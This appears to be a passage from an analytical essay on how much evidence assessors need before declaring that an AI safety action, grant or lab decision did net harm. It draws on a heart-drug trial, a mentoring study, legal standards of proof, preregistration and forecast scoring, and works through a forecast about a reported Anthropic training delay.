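An assessor who thinks Omar's computer test was 60 per cent likely to have done net harm still has to decide whether that is enough to call it net-negative. The answer depends on what people will do with the verdict and how much harm a wrong one would do. The strongest evidence that well-meant actions can do more harm than good comes from medicine and criminology, where researchers have tested such actions by experiment. Those cases show what kind of evidence assessors of AI safety actions have to do without.

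### Heart drugs that raised the death rate

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that drugs to suppress the extra beats would save lives. American regulators approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985, although *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that early safety data already linked it to new rhythm problems, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether such drugs prevented deaths.

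The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra heartbeats, then randomly gave the patient either that drug or a placebo. In the final count for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). If the drugs had made no difference, a gap that wide would occur in roughly one trial in ten thousand.

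The researchers stopped both drugs in 1989, when an interim analysis showed the extra deaths. They then tested a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial that tried to enrol patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that trial early too, because more patients were dying on the drug.

The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats in every patient in the trial, so anyone who counted only those would have called the drugs a success. Fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so tracking nonfatal problems would not have revealed the danger either. A funder could make the same mistake about a safety project that raises a model's score on a safety test.

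The researchers also didn't have to explain the deaths to prove that the two drugs caused them, and their report left the mechanism unknown. Because they assigned the drugs at random, they didn't have to argue for each link in a causal chain, as an accuser of OpenAI does.

### Mentoring that may have harmed the boys

Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a friendly adult could keep boys out of trouble in poor districts of two Massachusetts cities. Psychologists matched 650 boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, such as health, intelligence and home life, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Wartime shortages then forced the study to drop 72 pairs, leaving 253 (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*).

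Counsellors visited the boys about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, sent nearly half to summer camp and advised their families. The other boys got no special help. Researchers have compared the two groups four times since.

| Follow-up | Outcome | Mentored | Not mentored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 (using the original 325 pairs) | Had appeared in court | 96 | 92 |
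| 1956 | Convicted of a serious crime | 107 | 95 |
| 1975–79 | At least one of several bad outcomes | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–18 (235 pairs) | Had died | 220 | 210 |

The differences in 1948 and 1956 were small enough to be due to chance. The study's reputation for doing harm comes from the 1970s, when the men were middle-aged. McCord (1981), in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, counted a man's outcome as bad if he had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. A gap of ten percentage points would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred.

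*A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reported, however, that the men's own evaluations suggested the programme had helped. Without the comparison group, a reviewer who interviewed them would probably have recommended more mentoring. An assessor should remember this when engineers at a frontier lab praise a safety programme they took part in.

The evidence on deaths is less clear. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, looked for the men 72 years after the programme ended and found no statistically significant difference in how many had died, how soon, or from what kind of cause. They concluded that the programme's harmful effect on mortality seen in middle age had not persisted.

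But their results don't show that the mentoring was harmless. For death before 40, the ratio between the groups was 1.15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the programme may have nearly halved early deaths or more than doubled them. The ratio for all deaths was 1.05, but because 210 of the 235 unmentored men had already died, it could not have exceeded 1.12 even if every mentored man had died. Comparing how quickly the men died is more informative. The mentored men's death rate was 18 per cent higher, with an interval from 2 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher, which suggests harm but doesn't establish it.

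The finding from the 1970s has its own weaknesses. Before the programme began, the unmentored boys were slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. The organisers also broke the randomisation in 48 cases, mostly by putting brothers in the same group. McCord ignored the pairing in her first analysis but used it in her second.

There is no settled explanation for the harm either. McCord at first thought the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations and left them disillusioned. She later found evidence that the harm came largely from the summer camps, where troubled boys could learn bad habits from one another. Welsh (2025), in *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending*, favours this explanation. But counsellors chose which boys went to camp, so the campers may have been the boys most likely to get into trouble anyway.

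The mentoring therefore seems to have done harm on some outcomes and no detectable harm on others. A critic who quoted only the 1970s figures would mislead readers, as would a defender who quoted only the 2019 study.

### What AI safety cases lack

The heart trial had a randomised comparison, an outcome the researchers named in advance, and many subjects. The disputes about OpenAI, Anthropic, RLHF and the Open Philanthropy grant have none of these.

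The heart researchers didn't have to argue about the baseline because their trial was randomised, so the placebo group showed roughly what would have happened without the drug. Habryka and Christiano had no control group and had to argue about what John Schulman would have done.

The researchers had said they would count deaths, so they couldn't switch to counting heartbeats when the results on deaths were bad. The mentoring study is weaker on this point. Cabot set out mainly to prevent delinquency, and the two follow-ups that measured crime soon afterwards found no effect. McCord found the harm when she looked at many more outcomes, which made it more likely that she would find a difference by chance. Nobody in the RLHF dispute had named a measure of harm before ChatGPT came out.

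The number of patients mattered because most people in both groups survived. A trial of 30 patients with the same death rates would have had about two deaths, too few to support any conclusion. AI safety has no comparably large sample, since there is only one OpenAI and one Anthropic.

Funders could run experiments on some small decisions, for instance by drawing lots among equally strong applicants for a training programme and checking later who went to work on capabilities. They can't randomise the founding of a company. An assessor who required proof from a randomised trial for every action would never find actions of this kind net-negative, including any that did great harm.

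### Where the threshold comes from

An assessor can make two mistakes. Declaring that a good action did net harm is a false condemnation, and its cost is F. Failing to declare that a harmful action did net harm is a missed reversal, and its cost is M. If p is the probability that the action did net harm, then:

expected cost of declaring a reversal = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of not declaring one = p × M

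Declaring is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which happens when:

p > F ÷ (F + M)

In *Comment on Laudan*, Koppl (2018) credits a 1968 paper by the lawyer John Kaplan with the same reasoning about criminal trials. The loss assigned to each mistake should be the whole difference it makes. M, for example, includes the good that a correct warning would have done.

Suppose a false condemnation is three times as bad as a missed reversal. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, so the assessor should not condemn Omar's test at 60 per cent. If the loss from a missed reversal, M, is 1 unit, condemning the test has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units, while keeping quiet has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units.

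Now suppose that the evidence is the same but a missed reversal is three times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25 per cent, and Omar's test is far above it.

The amount of proof required depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so an assessor can say that one is about three times as bad as the other without putting a monetary value on anyone's reputation. The assessor should state this ratio before looking at the evidence, because anyone who already knows that the probability is 60 per cent can choose a ratio that gives whichever verdict they prefer.

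Doctors already think this way about treatment. The law article *Burden of Proof* points out that it would be absurd to operate only when a disease was more than 50 per cent likely, whatever the operation and the disease. A doctor will prescribe a cheap, safe pill on a suspicion but wants much better evidence before major surgery.

### Ending a grant, publishing a verdict and learning a lesson

One file of evidence can justify one of these responses and not another, because the mistakes cost different amounts.

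When Ines's grant comes up for renewal, the foundation has to consider what another year of funding would do. Her method is already public, so more money might do no further harm even if the first grant was net-negative. Ending a good project could break up her team, and continuing a bad one could speed up AI again. If those mistakes are about equally bad, the foundation should stop funding her when it thinks the probability of net harm is above 50 per cent. In practice it can often stop at a lower probability, because another project may be a better use of the money even if hers does no harm. If the foundation has estimates of how large the gains and losses might be, it should compare the average outcomes of its options instead of using a threshold.

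Publishing a verdict that Ines's grant made the world more dangerous is a more serious step, because it could damage her career and frighten other researchers away from useful work, and many readers would never see a correction. Keeping quiet is also risky, because another funder might repeat the mistake. A threshold of 75 per cent or higher seems right for most verdicts that name somebody. Even then, an assessor who published forty verdicts, each 75 per cent likely to be correct, should expect about ten to be wrong.

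How much evidence a research lesson needs depends on what people must do to follow it. "Before funding a tool, ask a few engineers whether it would speed up training" takes an afternoon to follow, so a 25 per cent chance that the last such grant did net harm is more than enough reason to adopt it. "Never fund research that makes models more useful" could rule out much of the best safety work, so it needs much stronger evidence, from more than one case.

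Cardiologists may have drawn too broad a lesson from the heart trial, which tested people who had recently had heart attacks. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, guidelines then extended the warning to other drugs of the same class and to other kinds of heart disease, without relevant data. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that this pushed patients onto other drugs with many harmful side effects of their own. More recent evidence on some of the patients the trial excluded looks better. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a study of 175 children on flecainide, 20 of them with congenital heart disease, in which none had a cardiac arrest. That study had no placebo group and the original trial excluded such patients, so neither proves whether the drug is safe for them.

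### What the courts require

Courts require more proof for some decisions than for others. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, but a civil jury, which needed less proof, later found him liable for the same killings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives rough probabilities for the three main standards of proof in American law. The third column of the table lists the ratio of harms that would justify each standard, calculated from these probabilities.

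| Standard | Rough probability | Implied cost of a false condemnation | Suitable use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | Over 50% | Equal to a missed reversal | Private decisions, such as whether to renew a grant |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75–80% | 3 to 4 times a missed reversal | A published verdict that a named action did net harm |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | About 95% | 19 times a missed reversal | An accusation of deliberate wrongdoing, or a permanent ban on funding somebody |

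None of them suits a cheap research lesson, which needs less than any court would accept.

The probabilities attached to legal standards of proof are an interpretation. Some judges have refused to define reasonable doubt at all because they think jurors already understand it, and some scholars think a verdict should rest on the best explanation of the evidence instead of on a probability. Courts also hardly vary their standards with the stakes. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, observes that the International Criminal Court applies the same standard to war crimes as a local court does to petty theft. A fixed standard can't be adjusted to suit the defendant, and a funder can get most of that advantage by publishing its thresholds for each kind of decision before any case comes up.

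When a claim about an AI safety action has several parts, assessors should apply the threshold of proof to the whole claim rather than follow the courts' approach. A plaintiff who shows that two independent facts are each 70 per cent likely seems to meet the civil standard, even though the chance that both are true is only 49 per cent.

### Starting beliefs and missing evidence

How strong the evidence has to be also depends on where the assessor starts. Using the odds form of Bayes' rule:

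likelihood ratio needed = odds at the threshold ÷ starting odds

The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker who put a typical action's chance of doing good at about 60 per cent would start with a 40 per cent chance of net harm, or odds of 2 to 3. To reach a threshold of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, the grantmaker would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 4.5. Someone who started at 10 per cent would need a ratio of 27, and someone who started at 75 per cent would need no evidence at all.

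Koppl raises this problem about a proposal to convict repeat offenders on clear and convincing evidence, which he takes to mean a 70 per cent probability of guilt. A defendant's record alone could persuade jurors that he was more than 70 per cent likely to be guilty, and they could then convict him even if the other evidence pointed slightly towards innocence.

The danger is greater with low thresholds. If 40 per cent of safety grants do net harm, then every grant meets a 25 per cent threshold for being declared net-negative before anyone examines it. Philosophers of law discuss a similar case about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, but most people think it would be wrong for the organisers to win a lawsuit against a spectator on that basis alone.

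Philosophers disagree about why a base rate isn't enough for a verdict on a particular case. For an AI safety verdict, the practical reason is that a base rate applies equally to every grant in the group, so readers can't use it to distinguish one grant from another. A funder can reasonably use the base rate to decide how cautious to be in general, but an assessor who names a particular grant should have evidence about that grant.

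The probability also doesn't show how much of the relevant evidence the assessor has seen. Some legal scholars think a court should refuse to find against a defendant when the case lacks evidence that a careful investigation would have produced. An assessor should at least list the documents that ought to exist and say which are missing.

### Who has to prove it

Courts usually require the accuser to prove the case, and there are good reasons to keep that rule for AI safety. Critics can easily think of a way almost any project might have sped up AI, but a researcher would find it nearly impossible to prove that it didn't, because the project could have influenced somebody they never met. If researchers had to disprove every such claim, cautious people would avoid the field and leave it to those who didn't care about being accused.

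The case for putting the burden of proof on the actor is that it created the risk and has the evidence. A lab that builds more powerful AI exposes everyone to the danger, and hardly anyone agreed to it. Only Tern knows where its engineers learned Ines's method, so a critic who has to prove the point without Tern's files will usually fail, even if the charge is true. If critics carried the burden, a company could protect itself by keeping poor records or refusing to share them.

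Either rule would also change whom critics target. Koppl warns that if courts made it easier to convict people with criminal records, the police would have more reason to blame them for unsolved crimes. In AI safety, the easiest targets are organisations that publish their reasoning. Critics of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI can quote what the funder itself published about its conflicts of interest. They would have no such material on a funder that published nothing. If publishing their reasoning mainly helps critics attack them, funders will stop doing it.

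The fairest arrangement is to divide the burden of proof. The accuser should state a testable charge and offer some evidence specific to the case. The actor should then produce the relevant records or let someone trustworthy inspect them in private. After that, the accuser still has to persuade the assessor that the action did net harm.

If the actor refuses to release its records, the assessor can count the refusal as evidence, but usually not as strong evidence, because lawyers tell innocent companies to keep quiet too. If companies with damaging records are one and a half times as likely to refuse as companies without them, a refusal raises a 50 per cent probability that the records are damaging to only 60 per cent. The refusal should also count only on the points the records would have covered. Tern's silence about its training methods, for example, is not evidence of how much good Ines's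 work did elsewhere.

Defenders who make claims of their own have to support them. A critic's failure to prove net harm doesn't show that Anthropic lowered overall risk, as its founders hoped. People deciding whether to work there or invest in it are entitled to ask for evidence that it did.

The burden of proof should also be heavier before an action than after it. A company that wants to release a risky model can still wait while somebody tests it, so it is reasonable to require the company to show that the release is safe enough. It is too late to delay a release from 2022, and a mistake in judging it would now mainly harm reputations and future decisions.

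### A scale of verdicts

The proposed scale below combines the causal tests, measurements and legal standards already described. It has more than two levels because a verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty" would leave out most of what an assessor learns. No court or funder uses this scale, and its percentages are judgements that others may want to change.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Charge rejected | A link that the charge can't do without is almost certainly false |
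| Unresolved | The evidence meets none of the other standards, and the assessor names the missing evidence that would matter most |
| Harmful effect shown | The whole causal chain is at least 75% likely, every link has evidence specific to the case, and some of that evidence comes from somebody other than the accuser |
| Net harm likely | All of the above, and an estimate that sets benefits and harms against the same baseline makes net harm at least 75% likely |
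| Net harm established | Net harm is at least 95% likely, and at least 75% likely under any other baseline or value of a lost week that a reasonable defender might choose; independent evidence shows the size of the main harm; the actor has had a chance to reply |

Each verdict should name the action, the period and the effects it covers, so that nobody applies it too broadly, as doctors may have done with the heart trial. To call the result a sign reversal, the assessor also needs a record showing that people expected the action to do good. Defenders who want a verdict of "net benefit likely" or "net benefit established" should meet the same percentages.

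"Unresolved" is a verdict with its own costs, because people go on funding similar projects while they wait. Call the cost of leaving the question open U. Leaving it open is the best choice when p is between these two values:

U ÷ M and 1 − U ÷ F

If M is 1, F is 3 and U is 0.5, the assessor should clear the action when the probability of net harm is below 50 per cent, condemn it when the probability is above 83 per cent, and leave the question open in between. As the harm from waiting (U) increases, the two thresholds move closer together. When U reaches 0.75, they meet at 75 per cent, the threshold from the original formula. An assessor who leaves every question open is implicitly assuming that delay does almost no harm.

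The heart drugs meet the standard for "net harm established" for patients like those in the trial, over the months it lasted. The mentoring programme probably deserves "net harm likely". A randomised comparison found that the mentored men did worse on a broad measure of their lives, but small differences between the groups at the start and unclear results on mortality keep it from the top grade.

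The early work on RLHF qualifies as "harmful effect shown", at least for people who count lost preparation time as a harm, because Christiano himself guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few days. The work's net effect is unresolved, and the most useful missing evidence would show how close other companies were to having a popular chatbot in late 2022.

We don't yet know whether Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI even had a harmful effect. Settling that would require budgets showing what OpenAI would have cut without the money.

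An assessor who publishes "harmful effect shown" should state the verdict on the net effect in the same sentence. Otherwise, many readers will take a finding that RLHF shortened AI timelines by a few days to mean that the world would be better off without RLHF.

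## Writing down predictions before acting

When Habryka and Christiano debated RLHF, both already knew how popular ChatGPT was, and they had to choose a measure of harm while arguing about the result.

Preregistration means fixing predictions, and the method for checking them, in a dated record before the results exist. It stops people from choosing the outcome, the period or the comparison after seeing which choice gives the answer they want.

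Suppose Omar's charity waits until 2029 to judge its computer test, and the test in fact changed nothing. The charity can look at five outcomes, such as accidents or new laws, over two periods and against two groups of companies. That makes 20 possible comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The true figure would be lower, because the comparisons overlap. A critic could search the same 20 comparisons for harm and would be about as likely to find some. Both sides could be honest, since people easily believe that the comparison that supported their view was the natural one to make.

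If the charity registers one main comparison, it can still look at the other 19. Readers will know which one it chose in advance, and can treat a surprising result among the rest as something to check on new data.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence for preregistration comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. The researchers in every trial published in 2000 or later had publicly registered their main outcome before publishing, while none of those in the earlier trials had.

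| Trials | Benefit on the main outcome | No clear effect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 published before 2000 | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| 25 published in 2000 or later | 2 | 22 | 1 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57 per cent to 8 per cent. (The one early trial that found harm was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.)

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to pick the main outcome afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported a success, almost the same rate as before registration.

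Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60 per cent before, 64 per cent after), so the drop didn't come from later trials comparing new drugs with good existing ones instead. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but companies want good results, so their involvement doesn't explain the drop. Leaving failures unpublished doesn't explain it either, because that would have made the results look better.

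Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become much more involved in running the trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain.

Differences in what the trials measured may explain part of the drop. By a rough count, 10 of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Only 4 of the 25 later trials used a main outcome of that kind. But among trials that counted illness or death, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 before 2000 to 1 of 21 afterwards.

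Registration arrived for all these trials at once, so nobody can separate its effect from everything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their study can't show cause. A 2009 study of cancer drugs, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, found that registered trials favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones, even after the researchers allowed for size, blinding and company sponsorship. They suggest that companies may have registered their most promising trials early.

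The drop is therefore suggestive at best. The 12 trials that found a benefit on some other outcome are better evidence, because they show how much choice researchers had within the same trials, regardless of other changes in medicine.

### What a usable prediction contains

"Ines's method will help safety more than it helps capabilities" is a prediction, but nobody could ever check it. A usable one has six parts:

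- an indicator, meaning something observable that is close to the harm or benefit people care about
- a probability
- a date by which the event must happen
- a data source
- a resolver, the person who decides whether it happened
- the result that would count as a reversal

For Ines's grant, the foundation might write:

> There is a 30 per cent chance that by 31 December 2028 at least one of the five largest AI companies will say in a technical report that it used Ines's method to train a released model. Two engineers outside the foundation, acceptable to both Ines and her critics, will read the reports and decide. If this happens, and no company has reported using the method in a safeguard by the same date, we will treat the grant as probably net-negative.

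When people write down predictions, they are most likely to leave out which results would count as failure. In 2017, Open Philanthropy listed good follow-up questions about its OpenAI grant but didn't say which answers would mean failure.

One way to find reversal conditions is to imagine that the project has already failed. Christiano, in *AMA* (short for "ask me anything"), took questions online in the spring of 2021, and a reader asked him to suppose that a hundred years later his research had clearly been bad for the world. What had happened? Christiano gave five possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible:

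1. He had crowded out people who would have done better work.
2. He had persuaded others of things that turned out to be wrong.
3. He had given irresponsible projects a respectable cover.
4. He had made people worry too little.
5. His methods had significantly hastened the arrival of dangerous AI.

Most of these could become predictions, each with a date and a source. For the third, he could have named the companies he considered irresponsible and predicted how often they would cite his work when defending a release.

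Christiano added that for anyone making a serious effort to do good, having no effect is usually a more important possibility than doing net harm. The heart trials fit this, since 22 of the 25 registered ones found no clear effect. So anyone writing down a prediction should also state which results would mean the action made no difference. Otherwise supporters will tend to count a small change as a success and critics will tend to count it as a failure.

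### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose Mara, the grantmaker, makes three forecasts about a new tool. She gives an 80 per cent chance that the team will finish it within a year, 30 per cent that a frontier lab will use it in training, and 60 per cent that a lab will find a dangerous flaw with it. The team finishes, a lab uses the tool in training, and no lab finds a flaw. Her scores are:

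(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

(0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36

The average is 0.89 ÷ 3, or about 0.30. Mara would have done slightly better by answering "50 per cent" every time, which requires no knowledge and scores 0.25. Three forecasts are far too few to judge her by, but thirty or forty would start to show whether she was overconfident.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Mara believes something is 70 per cent likely, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

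A good score shows that Mara can forecast, but not that her grants do good, because she could correctly predict every consequence of a harmful grant. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

### A live case: Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

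Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If pretraining is what limits that progress, losing six weeks now sets Anthropic back about as much as losing twelve weeks would have then.

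The delay may slow the frontier by much less than six weeks. Suppose Anthropic would have finished its next model two weeks before a rival finished an equally good one. After a six-week delay, the rival finishes four weeks ahead of Anthropic, and the frontier has slowed by only two weeks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how careful the rival is and what Anthropic does with the extra time.

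Outsiders will find some of this hard to check. The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. But it notes that the company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

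The prospectus also shows that Anthropic took the decision at least five weeks before most people heard of it. Outsiders can still write predictions before most of the action's results, though no longer before the action itself. The example below, dated 5 December 2026, does this, and all its probabilities are illustrative.

**Action:** Anthropic delays pretraining its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027.

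**Baseline:** Anthropic starts in November and makes all its other recent safety changes anyway.

**Yardstick:** the chance that somebody steals a dangerous model, or that people lose control of one, before the end of 2028.

| Prediction | Probability with the delay | Probability without it | Deadline | Source and resolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pretrains the new model entirely on its restricted computing clusters | 65% | 45% | 31 December 2027 | Training records, read by an outside evaluator |
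| Another company's model leads Epoch AI's capability index on the day before Anthropic releases the new model | 60% | 50% | 31 December 2027 | The published index, read by the panel |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta announces, after 5 December 2026, that it has put off pretraining a frontier model by at least four weeks for safety reasons | 20% | 8% | 30 June 2027 | Company statements and filings, read by the panel |

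The panel has three members: a critic of Anthropic, a defender, and somebody both of them accept.

> The forecaster will reverse their judgment and treat the delay as probably net-negative if all of these happen by the deadlines: the evaluator finds that Anthropic pretrained the model outside the restricted clusters; no other lab follows; and a company with weaker safeguards takes the lead less than six weeks before Anthropic releases the new model.

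The six-week limit in the condition helps establish whether Anthropic's delay caused the rival to be first. If the rival's model came out four weeks before Anthropic's, Anthropic would probably have been first on its original schedule. If it came out four months before, the rival would have been first anyway. The panel should rank the companies' safeguards now, before anyone knows which company will be first.

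The first prediction is about the clusters because they are part of what the delay is supposed to achieve. Mathur describes them as highly restricted systems, meant to make it harder for hackers to steal Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, but that number would be a poor indicator because the fixes came before the announcement and a count doesn't distinguish dangerous flaws from trivial ones. A company could keep increasing the number without making its models any harder to steal, just as the heart drugs suppressed extra beats while more patients died.

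The deadlines for the first two predictions are more than a year away because a frontier model takes months to train and test. The new model would probably not be out by March 2027 on either schedule, so a forecast about who was leading then would not test that model's effect.

Other changes at Anthropic could distort the results. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, so a rival might lead the index only because Anthropic was holding back a finished model. The panel should therefore find out how many weeks Anthropic held back the new model after it was ready, and subtract them before applying the six-week limit.

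The evaluator may also lack the access needed to check the predictions. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are withholding some of it, partly to protect intellectual property. If the evaluator can't see the training records, the first prediction and the reversal condition both remain unresolved.

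None of the news from the first five days settles any of the predictions. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, hours after Amodei's announcement. That doesn't count as following, because they didn't announce a delay, and Tech Trenches notes that their proposal had no numerical threshold or timeline. The Business Times also mentions recent delays at OpenAI. These came before Amodei's announcement, so it can't have caused them, and they make it harder to attribute any later delay at OpenAI to Anthropic's example.

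Anthropic's share price shows why it helps to choose the comparison in advance. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but they had fallen the week before, and Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the company that same day, so index funds had to buy. A supporter could still take the rise as proof that investors reward caution and that rivals will therefore copy it. Anyone planning to use the share price as evidence would have had to say beforehand how to allow for the earlier fall and the index funds' buying.

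The table is more useful if a critic fills in the same rows. Suppose a defender of the delay gives a 20 per cent chance that another lab follows, and a critic gives 4 per cent. If a lab does follow, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.04, or 5, in the defender's favour. If none does, the ratio is only 0.96 ÷ 0.80, or 1.2, in the critic's favour. Both sides would know before the deadline how much each result should change their views.

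### The column that never resolves

By the end of 2027, the panel should be able to score most of the forecasts in the "with the delay" column, but it will never be able to score those in the column beside it, because Anthropic didn't start in November. Scoring one column isn't enough to test the claimed effect of the delay, which is the difference between the two. The specimen implies that the delay raises the chance of another lab following from 8 per cent to 20, but a forecaster could be right about the 20 and badly wrong about the 8.

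Preregistering predictions prevents people from changing the question afterwards, but it can't show what would have happened without the action. This is the main weakness of using predictions to judge whether an action was net-negative.

A funder with many applicants can do somewhat better by forecasting, before it decides whom to fund, what each applicant will do with the grant and without it. It can later check the first forecast for the applicants it funds and the second for those it rejects. If its forecasts for rejected applicants prove accurate, that is some reason to trust its forecasts of what the funded applicants would have done without a grant. But the funder chose the applicants it thought were best, and its accuracy about the rest may not carry over to them.

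A lottery removes that problem. The funder accepts the clearly excellent applications, rejects the clearly poor ones, and draws lots among the middle ones it can't tell apart. The lottery's winners and losers should then differ, on average, only in whether they got the money.

The comparison needs a fairly large number of applicants. Suppose 8 of 20 grant winners later work on making AI more capable, compared with 4 of 20 losers. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide more than one time in five. If the figures were 40 of 100 and 20 of 100, chance would produce the gap only a few times in a thousand. Losers may also get money from another donor, which makes the grant's effect look smaller than it was.

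Even a large grant lottery can't measure acceleration directly. If one winner invents a technique that brings powerful AI forward by a month, it arrives a month sooner for the losers too, so comparing the two groups won't detect the effect. A lottery can measure how grants affect their recipients, but that is only one step in the causal chain from grants to acceleration.

A lottery would also have been useless for evaluating Anthropic's delay. Amodei could have tossed a coin to decide whether to start in November, but that would have produced a single outcome at one company, with nothing to compare it with.

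Funders that dislike lotteries can compare projects just above and just below the funding line. If reviewers score applications out of 100 and the money runs out at 70, a project with 71 points and one with 69 are probably about equally good, though only one gets a grant. A funder can make this comparison with old records if it kept the scores and can find out what the rejected applicants did next.

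The comparison fails if reviewers move projects they like above the line, because the projects on either side are then no longer alike. It also shows only what happens to borderline projects. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came with a board seat and wasn't the last item above a line in a ranked list, so a study of Open Philanthropy's borderline grants would show little about it.

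Staggered adoption suits tools and rules that many organisations will eventually use. A charity with free monitoring software could offer it to twelve companies, three at a time, in random order. At each stage it could compare the safety budgets of companies that had the software with the budgets of those still waiting. This would be a good test of the argument from September 2026 that companies spend less on safety when somebody else does the work.

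Companies that know the software is coming may cut their budgets early, though, and the comparison ends once everyone has it, so it can't detect slow effects. There are also too few frontier labs for this kind of comparison, and those still waiting would react to the ones that had gone first. The third prediction in the specimen is about that influence of one lab on another.

For one-off actions, the most practical substitute is to predict what records will show about the alternative. A critic of Anthropic could write down a 40 per cent chance that documents made public by 2030 will show the restricted clusters could not have been ready before January. If so, Anthropic might have had to choose between waiting and training on less secure machines, and the delay would look less like a sacrifice. The forecast can be resolved, although that may take a lawsuit, and the answer would establish only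 what Anthropic had planned.

### A prediction that nobody registered

In a later debate about whether safety researchers speed up AI, one participant said that Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, had predicted a good deal of acceleration in 2021. The participant thought the prediction looked right in hindsight.

The comment seems to be a reply to Christiano in the same question-and-answer session. He had argued that even if he worked full-time on advancing AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the work on making AI safe. The commenter objected that if safety researchers are broadly right about AI, they must understand something important about its future that most other researchers have missed, and so might contribute "as much as a much larger fraction of the field".

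This is a good argument, and some later events fit it, such as safety researchers developing RLHF and founding Anthropic. But it can't be scored as a prediction, because it has no date, probability or measure of contribution, and it includes the word "maybe". If safety researchers had turned out to matter little, nobody could have shown that the comment was wrong.

The commenter also wrote that Christiano's overall point still stood. The comment therefore suggests that safety researchers might speed AI up more than Christiano thought, but critics shouldn't cite it as a prediction that the researchers' work would do more harm than good.

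A version that someone could have scored might have read:

> There is a 60 per cent chance that, by 1 May 2026, a panel of five machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety will list the ten techniques that have done most to improve language models since 2021, and will credit at least three of them mainly to people who were working on AI safety in 2021.

The 60 per cent figure and the three techniques are illustrative, and Barnes might have chosen quite different ones. If Christiano had given his own probability too, the result would have favoured one forecast over the other. Someone could still convene such a panel today, but its members would already know about ChatGPT, and whoever set the threshold could guess their likely answers.

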